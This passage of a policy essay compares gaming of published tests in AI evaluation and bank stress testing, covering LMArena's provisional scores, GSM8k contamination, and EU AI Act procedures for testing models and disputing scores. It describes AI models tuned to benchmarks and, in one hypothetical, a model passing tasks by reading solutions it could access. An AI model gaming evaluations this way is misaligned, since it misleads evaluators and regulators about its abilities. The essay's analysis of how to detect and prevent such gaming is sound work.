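Singh and colleagues recommended that the Arena permanently publish every score, including scores for private versions, and limit how many versions a developer can test at once, perhaps to three. LMArena accepted neither idea. It said that its rules on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and were open to every developer, and that it had tested nine such models for Cohere in 2025. But it promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would label the model's score "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 new votes after release.

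Under its September 2025 policy, LMArena marks the score of any model it tested before release as preliminary until enough new votes arrive, however many versions the developer tried. Developers may still test several versions, see the results privately and choose which to publish. New votes remove the advantage of a lucky score, because the luck does not repeat. A model trained to please Arena voters keeps its advantage, however, since the new voters are likely to have similar tastes.

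### Stress tests for banks

Each year the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, estimates how large banks would fare in an imaginary recession. It feeds data from each bank into 21 models, which project the bank's losses and income over nine quarters. Every June it publishes each bank's results, including projected losses and capital ratios. A capital ratio compares the money a bank has available to absorb losses with its assets, weighted by risk.

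Since 2020 these results have helped set a capital requirement called the stress capital buffer. The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) explains that the buffer equals the fall in the bank's main capital ratio, from its starting point to its lowest point in the test, plus a year of planned dividends. A bank that starts at 12%, falls to 9.5% and plans dividends worth 0.6% of its risk-weighted assets would have a buffer of 2.5 + 0.6 = 3.1%. If it could raise the low point to 9.8% without becoming safer, its buffer would fall to 2.8%. With $500 billion in risk-weighted assets, it would then need $1.5 billion less capital.

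Banks and the public could see the scores, but for years the Federal Reserve withheld the full models. From 2019 it described their structure and listed the main variables, but not in enough detail for a bank to predict its own result accurately. In December 2024 it announced that it would propose disclosing the full models. Business groups had challenged the secrecy in court, and according to Mondaq's *Federal Reserve requests comment on proposal to enhance the transparency and accountability*, they argued that it violated the law on how federal agencies make rules.

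In October 2025 the Federal Reserve's board voted 6–1 to propose publishing the equations, variables and coefficients of its stress-test models, and inviting public comment each year on the scenarios and on any major change to the models. It expected outside experts to help improve the models, and banks to plan better if they understood how each line of business affected their capital requirements.

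#### How a bank could use the equations

Michael Barr, the governor who voted against the proposal, argued that banks would tune their balance sheets to the published models. His *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (Barr, 2025) predicted that they would buy assets whose risks the models underestimate, make temporary adjustments to look safer, and add hedges they could not maintain in a real crisis.

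Here is an example of his first prediction, with invented numbers. The published model predicts a 4% loss in a recession on two kinds of loan, A and B. The bank's own records suggest losses of 3% on A and 7% on B, and B pays more interest. If the bank moves $10 billion from A to B, its stress test result stays the same, but it should expect to lose another $400 million in a recession.

A bank would find it hard to discover this from its scores, because it gets at most one set of results a year, and both the scenario and its own loans change between tests. If the models' equations are published, a bank can learn how the test works and try as many portfolios as it likes on its own computers before choosing one. Barr warned that if many banks find the same weakness, they may all take on the same underestimated risk.

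Barr also noted that the proposal acknowledged gaming would increase but did not estimate by how much, and that the board could not make the models secret again after publishing them. He expected banks to complain about models that overstate their losses but not about those that understate them, which would lower capital requirements over time.

Supporters of disclosure had two replies. Michelle Bowman, now the board's vice chair for supervision, thought the concern overstated. According to American Banker's *Bowman critiques stress tests for volatility, duplicity and opacity*, she wanted the Federal Reserve to watch how banks used the information and change the test if they gamed it. The House Financial Services Committee put the blame on the models, arguing that if a bank could improve its result without reducing its risk, this would expose a weakness in the model. The second reply is right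 about loans A and B, where the model is wrong about B. But every model is wrong somewhere, and publishing one lets banks find its errors before the regulator does. (The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, also called the worry misplaced or greatly overstated.)

#### What followed

In February 2026 the board kept existing buffers in place until 2027 so it could calculate new ones with models that had been through public comment. Barr (2026) dissented in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, saying the delay would leave banks with outdated requirements. The Federal Reserve (2026) still ran the test that year. All 32 banks stayed above their minimum, and their combined capital ratio fell by 1.6 percentage points, but the results did not affect any bank's requirements.

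The board approved the final rules on 30 September 2026, again by 6–1 with Barr opposed (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The changes, summarised in TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*, largely follow the proposal. From 2028, buffers will depend on the average of a bank's last two results. Banks with large trading businesses will face two hypothetical market shocks each year, and the Federal Reserve will count whichever causes the greater loss, so banks will gain less by preparing for only one. The board expects its changes to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without materially changing their total.

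So far, then, the evidence from banking consists of predictions. The first test since disclosure that can change a bank's buffer will take place in 2027. Even if banks then do much better, tuning will be only one possible reason, because the Federal Reserve has also been changing its models. Barr calculated that the proposed credit, market and operational risk models would have raised projected capital by about $115 billion if the board had used them in 2024 or 2025. (The board expected a change to its revenue model to offset most of this, and he doubted that the offset would last.)

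### Telling improvement from tuning

The most direct way to tell real improvement from tuning is the comparison behind SecureBio's holdout check, between results on familiar items and results on fresh ones. Suppose that an AI developer releases a new version of its model, and that an evaluator tests both versions on the old tasks and on newly written ones. The scores below are invented:

| Version | Familiar tasks | Fresh tasks |
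|---|---|---|
| Old version | 70% | 68% |
| New version, real improvement | 85% | 83% |
| New version, tuning only | 85% | 69% |
| New version, some of each | 85% | 76% |

All three new versions gained 15 points on the familiar tasks. On the fresh tasks, the first gained 15, the second 1 and the third 8, so about half of the third version's gain is real.

Comparing the new version with the old one matters because the fresh tasks may be harder. Without that comparison, an evaluator who saw the new version score 85% on the familiar tasks and 83% on the fresh ones might suspect a little tuning, even though the old version had the same 2-point gap. If the old version had also been exposed to the familiar tasks, though, its gap could come from tuning. The evaluator could check whether the fresh tasks are harder by giving both sets to people, or to a model whose training ended before the familiar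 tasks were published.

*LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) cites a 2024 example of this comparison, in which researchers wrote a new set of school mathematics problems, GSM1k, to match a popular public test called GSM8k. Models in the Phi and Mistral families were up to 13% less accurate on the new set. Those models are now old, but the result shows how much a public test can overstate a model's ability. The drop was probably due to the models' exposure to the public questions, which were online for anyone to train on, and not to anything the developers learned from their scores. ARC Prize compares public with semi-private scores for the same reason.

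Errors in the answer key can distort the comparison. Cruz and Aji describe a corrected version of GSM8k on which Llama 405B made eight times as many errors as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The two had made the same number on the original because its faulty questions hid the difference. Faulty questions could also hide a drop caused by tuning if the familiar set has more of them than the fresh one.

#### When fresh items are not enough

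Retesting with new items of the same kind exposes memorised answers and lucky scores, but it can miss a model tuned to the style of the test. A chatbot trained to please Arena voters would probably please new voters too. To detect such tuning, an evaluator needs a different measure of the same quality, such as whether the answers are correct or whether users finish their work faster. The model that Singh and colleagues trained on Arena data did far better on Arena-style prompts but little better elsewhere, as would be expected from tuning to a style.

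The Federal Reserve could make a similar comparison by running each bank's portfolio through a second, secret model. A bank that moved $10 billion from loan A to loan B would get the same published result, but should get a worse secret one if the second model judges B more accurately. The Fed could also run new portfolios through the old models to separate changes in the banks from changes in the test. The 2026 results are a useful baseline because banks had less reason to tune their portfolios for a test that could not change their buffers.

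In sport, unannounced tests and new analyses of stored samples also make it hard for athletes to prepare. The Cologne laboratory analysed samples from the 1980 Moscow Olympics with a test that the athletes had no reason to prepare for at the time.

Cruz and Aji propose an AI contest in which developers would submit one fixed version of a model before anyone outside the organising committee knew the tasks, or even their type. The organisers would publish a hash of the encrypted tasks beforehand, so that outsiders could later confirm nobody had changed them. After scoring, they would release the tasks and the marking code. If someone found a marking error during the evaluation, the organisers would disclose it, correct it and rerun every entry.

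A developer could not enter 27 versions and publish only the luckiest result, but it would eventually see everything it needed to dispute its score. One drawback is the cost of writing a new test for every round. Another is that a developer that wanted to show it had fixed a problem would have to wait for the next round.

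## Whether an AI developer is owed what an accused person is owed

One reason to give an AI developer a weaker claim to its scores than a criminal defendant has is that the developer can change its model between tests, whereas a defendant cannot change the evidence. But a wrong result can also seriously harm a developer, and European law already gives companies that face large fines some of the rights of an accused person. Since August 2026 the EU has had detailed rules on how a developer can defend itself after the regulator tests its model. In the US, where testing is voluntary, a developer's rights depend mostly on its contract.

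### What a wrong result can cost

The EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to fine the developers of general-purpose AI models, which the Act calls providers. The maximum, set out in the European Commission's *Article 101*, is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A small company can therefore lose a larger share of its income than a big one. With a turnover of €100 million, the maximum is 15% of a year's sales. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, it would exceed €9 billion, according to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

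The Commission can also order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which might cost the provider more than the fine. Customers may leave after an official finding, even if a court later overturns it.

Outside evaluators can get results wrong because they often work in a hurry. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. They argue that more time and better access would make evaluators less likely to miss a dangerous ability or overestimate one.

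European human rights law gives companies, as well as people, the right to a fair trial. In *Menarini v. Italy* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights considered a €6 million fine that Italy's competition authority had imposed on a drug company. The judges treated the fine as criminal in nature because it was severe and meant to punish and deter, so the company had the right to a fair trial. They accepted that a regulator may impose such a fine if a court can then review it fully. Article 101 of the EU AI Act provides for that review by allowing the EU's Court of Justice to cancel, reduce or increase a fine on an AI provider.

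The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also gives "every person" *access to the file*, the right to see the evidence an authority holds when they face an official decision. The Commission cites this right in its rules on AI providers, so it accepts that the right covers companies in some form.

### Why a developer may be owed less

A developer can investigate its own model in ways that a defendant cannot investigate the state's evidence, because it holds the model and can run thousands of tasks on it. If the model passes 82% of hacking tasks in the developer's own tests, an official score of 83% will not surprise the developer. However, those tests would not reveal a fault in the regulator's marking, which the developer would need to find to overturn the result.

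The public also has more to lose if a dangerous model passes. Suppose that *p* is the probability that a model is dangerous, *L* is the loss from leaving a dangerous model on sale, and *R* is the loss from restricting a safe one. Restricting the model does less expected harm than leaving it on sale if

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *R*, which means *p* > *R* / (*L* + *R*)

If leaving a dangerous model on sale is ten times as bad as restricting a safe one, the regulator should act once the probability that the model is dangerous exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. Criminal law traditionally treats convicting an innocent person as worse than acquitting a guilty one. If it is ten times as bad, a court should convict only when the probability of guilt exceeds 10/11, or about 91%.

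This is a good argument for letting a regulator act on weaker evidence than a criminal court needs, and before a dispute is over, but not for hiding the evidence. A regulator with a 9% threshold still wants *p* to be accurate, and a developer that finds a marking error helps make it accurate.

Retraining is a better reason to withhold the details, though a regulator can guard against it by showing them to an outside expert instead.

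*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a compromise for private audits of AI companies. A company could correct factual errors in the draft findings, add evidence and respond to the preliminary conclusions. The auditor would record the company's objections, and an arbitrator could settle any remaining disputes. But the company would promise not to view, keep or train on the test's inputs and outputs without the auditor's consent. It could therefore dispute a conclusion, but might need the auditor's permission to see the answers it was based on.

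### Testing under the AI Act

Article 92 of the AI Act allows the Commission to test a model for two reasons (Future of Life Institute, *Article 92*). It may check whether the provider is obeying the Act, if the documents the provider has supplied are not enough, or investigate systemic risks, such as large-scale threats to public health or security, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission must explain why it wants access, but nothing in Article 92 requires it to tell the provider the result.

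These powers have applied since 2 August 2026. For models on the market before August 2025, they begin a year later, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026).

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure. It took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The regulation lets the Commission ask for as much access as the provider's own employees have, including to the model's weights and source code.

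#### Switching off the logs

A provider that recorded the Commission's questions could estimate the model's score by marking its answers, or train the model on the questions. Article 2(3) of the regulation therefore lets the Commission require the provider to disable any logging of the Commission's access, as far as necessary to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality.

Respondents to the Commission's March 2026 draft disagreed about this power. Uuk (2026) welcomed it in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, written on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, arguing that a provider that watched the tests could adapt its model to them. CCIA Europe, a technology trade association, objected in *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026)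 that providers need logs to detect intruders and that the AI Act itself requires them to keep their riskiest models secure.

Logs could also help resolve a dispute. Suppose the evaluators tested the model without its safeguards and mistakenly reported the score as that of the version on sale. The provider's log would show which version they had used. CCIA Europe suggested a controlled testing environment that keeps logs while protecting the Commission's confidentiality. If an independent party held those logs until a dispute arose, the provider could not use them to prepare for the test, but its experts could later check what had happened.

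The draft regulation allowed the Commission to make providers "disable and remove" logging. The final version keeps this power but drops the words "and remove".

#### Acting before a hearing

Under Article 5(3), the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. It can do so only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and evidence that at first sight points to an infringement. The regulation sets no time limit on such an order.

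CCIA Europe wanted the Commission to drop this power, arguing that the AI Act does not grant it and that the draft gave providers no hearing. Uuk wanted the Commission to be able to use it after proceedings had begun as well, because investigations of complex models take time and harm can spread quickly. The Commission kept the power but did not extend it.

A provider still has some protection under the AI Act itself. *Article 94*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, gives model providers the procedural rights in Article 18 of the EU's market surveillance regulation. Under Article 18, an authority must give the exact grounds for a measure and hear the company before taking it, or as soon as possible afterwards if the matter is too urgent. A provider could argue that "exact grounds" includes its score, but Article 18 does not mention test results.

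An interim measure is a little like pretrial detention, because the authority acts on a suspicion it has not yet proved. The calculation above supports giving the authority this power. But the measure could last for months, and the provider would have no clear right to the score during that time.

### Replying to the findings

Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and let it respond. Article 7 gives the provider at least 21 days. The draft had allowed 14, and CCIA Europe had asked for four weeks, or up to two months in complex cases. The Commission can set a longer deadline, and may extend it if the provider gives good reasons before it expires.

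The reply may not exceed 50 pages of 4,700 characters each, or about 40,000 words, and annexes of supporting evidence do not count towards the limit. The deadline is therefore likely to be a bigger problem than the length.

The regulation provides only for written replies, so it gives the provider no right to question the evaluators in person, the way a defendant can cross-examine an expert at trial. If outside experts did the testing, the provider may object that they lack independence or expertise. The Commission may dismiss an expert if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves the point.

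#### Who can see the file

Article 8 covers access to the file. The provider has no access until it receives the preliminary findings, and then it must ask. What it can see depends on who is looking:

| Reader | What the Commission provides |
|---|---|
| The provider | Documents mentioned in the findings, with confidential information blacked out |
| Named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts | The file without redactions, apart from excluded documents |

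The outside advisers cannot be the provider's employees, and they cannot pass on what they read to anyone who has not signed the Commission's terms. If an adviser takes a job with the provider or a competitor within three years of the investigation, both the adviser and the provider must tell the Commission.

This resembles Detroit Edison's offer to show its aptitude test to a psychologist. But the Commission can withhold a document even from outside experts in exceptional cases, and it can give them redacted documents to avoid disproportionate delay.

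Providers do not always want more disclosure, because one provider's file can contain another's trade secrets. CCIA Europe complained that the draft gave too many people access to sensitive material such as source code, and asked the Commission to limit outsiders' access to what they needed to know.

Article 8 applies only after the Commission issues preliminary findings, which it does when it is considering a fine. The Commission can order a provider to withdraw a model without issuing them. The provider could then rely on Article 94 and the Charter, but not on the detailed rules in Article 8, even if losing the market would hurt it more than a fine.

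#### Are score sheets internal documents?

Article 8(5) excludes the "internal documents" of the Commission and the scientific panel from the file. The article does not define the term, and it is unsettled whether a sheet listing which tasks a model passed would count as an internal document.

The Commission could argue that its staff produced the sheet for their own use. If it hired members of the scientific panel to run the test, it could say the same about their notes. The exclusion also covers "confidential information", which might include the test questions.

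The provider has a good argument for seeing the score sheet. Under the Commission's 2005 notice on access to the file in competition cases, parties cannot see internal documents because those documents are not evidence, but a score sheet is evidence if the case rests on it. The same notice gives companies access to the results and methodology of studies that the Commission commissions for a case. Under the AI regulation, the provider should always receive a non-confidential version of any document that the findings mention.

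The exclusion would therefore matter most for results that the findings leave out. Suppose the Commission ran the test twice, and the model passed 83 tasks the first time and 76 the second. If the findings cited only the first run, and the sheet from the second counted as internal, even the outside experts might never learn about the second run. The Massachusetts drivers had the same problem when the state disclosed the successful calibrations and withheld the failed ones.

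#### May a provider retrain on what it sees?

Article 8(10) limits the use of documents from the file to the same proceedings or related proceedings under the AI Act. It does not mention training, but it would probably bar a provider from training a model on disclosed tasks or results, because training is not part of the proceedings. This is an inference from the wording that no court has confirmed.

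If that reading is right, it could also stop a provider from using the file to make its model safer. An engineer who read in the file that the model had helped with a particular attack could not use the file to fix that weakness. The provider would have to find the weakness through its own tests or ask the Commission for permission.

The limit may also have a loophole. It covers documents that a provider obtains through access to the file, but the provider receives the preliminary findings separately, under Article 101. If the findings give the score as 83 out of 100, the limit may not apply to that number. Article 8(10) would then not prohibit the provider from aiming for 79 in its next version. The regulation also sets no specific penalty for breaking the limit, and a breach would be hard to detect.

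### A case from test to fine

Suppose a provider with a turnover of €20 billion has assured the Commission that its model cannot carry out serious cyberattacks. The scientific panel doubts this, and the Commission decides to test the model on 100 hacking tasks. The AI Act sets no pass mark, but these evaluators treat 80 or more passes as strong evidence that the assurance was wrong.

| Date in 2027 | Event | Can the provider see its score? |
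|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The Commission requests access and has logging switched off | There is no score yet |
| 15 April | The evaluators finish, and the model has passed 83 tasks | No right to see it |
| 3 May | The Commission takes the model off the market as an interim measure | Only if the Commission includes it in its reasons |
| 1 June | The Commission opens proceedings | Still no right to see it |
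| 1 September | The Commission sends its preliminary findings | Yes, if the findings give it or cite a document that does, and the Commission has not redacted it |
| 8 September | The provider's outside experts receive the file | The experts can see the detailed results, unless these count as internal or fall under another exception |
| 22 September | The provider's reply is due, on the shortest timetable | As above |
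| 15 December | The Commission imposes a fine | As above |

The provider has no clear way to get its score until four and a half months after the test, and its model is off the market for four of those months.

Suppose the outside experts discover that the model passed eight tasks only because the evaluators had left the solutions in a folder it could read. Without those passes, its score is 75, below the evaluators' threshold. The experts have two weeks to find the fault and explain it. They can describe it fully to the Commission, but they can tell the provider's engineers only what the terms of disclosure allow.

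If the experts want the provider itself to see a document it has not received, they have one week from 8 September to ask for a non-confidential version. They must show that the provider cannot defend itself properly without it. If another company supplied the document, the Commission must first ask that company to agree, which could use up much of the remaining time.

A corrected score might not end the case. A model that passes 75 hacking tasks may still be dangerous, and the Commission must decide whether the provider broke the Act intentionally or negligently, not just whether it failed a test. By contrast, a reading over the cutoff is enough to make a federal drug test positive.

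If the Commission rejects the reply, it can fine the provider up to €600 million. The provider can then challenge the fine in court, but the judges can also increase it. The public may never see the score, because the final regulation does not require the Commission to publish evaluation results. Uuk pointed out that the draft did not require this either.

This provider gets its score fairly late compared with a US federal defendant, who can ask for the government's test results before trial. But the provider's experts could see much more than the score, including other material in the file that weakens the Commission's case.

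### Voluntary testing in the United States

The US government tests AI models by agreement, so a developer can refuse. On 5 May 2026 CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their 2024 agreements, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

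According to NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI may test models before and after release, and in classified settings. Developers often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards, and evaluators from other agencies may take part. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

The announcement also mentions information-sharing and "voluntary product improvements", which suggests that developers hear about at least some of the findings. But the terms that would matter in a dispute are undisclosed:

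- whether developers receive a score, item-level results or only a general description
- whether they can reply before CAISI passes its findings to other agencies
- whether anyone outside CAISI can review a result
- whether developers may use the results in training

Brundage and colleagues report that developers and private evaluators usually work under individually negotiated, confidential contracts, though OpenAI has published excerpts from its own.

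A second federal scheme is even less open. In Executive Order 14409, signed in June 2026, President Trump asked developers to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order expressly gives no power to require a licence or permit (Alston & Bird, *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*, 2026).

Under the order, agencies measure a model's hacking ability with a classified benchmark. A model that reaches a classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", and the 30-day request applies to it. A developer could therefore learn whether its model is covered without learning the model's score or the threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the director of the National Security Agency both set the standard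 and decide which models meet it. The paper proposes adding federally funded research centres as independent assessors while leaving the final decision to the agencies.

The government finished the detailed framework by the start of August but has not published it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the government nor the companies have to release the results or say who took part. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* defends some of this secrecy because the tests could reveal hacking techniques useful to the government. That is a stronger reason to keep the tasks from the public than to keep a total score from the developer.

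A voluntary test can still be unfair. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials at the centre, now called CAISSI, had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about its independence. Anthropic has been in a separate dispute with the government since the Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk in March. A developer that suspected political influence over a result would have good reason to want the underlying records.

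State law offers little obvious help to a developer that wants its score. New York and California have passed a series of laws on frontier models, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). California's SB 53, from 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and summaries of their own risk assessments, including the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. It does not set up a state testing programme, so there is no official score for a developer to request. It is unclear whether any other state law gives developers a right to an evaluator's results. For now, a US developer that wants access to its score, or arbitration of disputes about it, should negotiate for these terms before it hands over the model.
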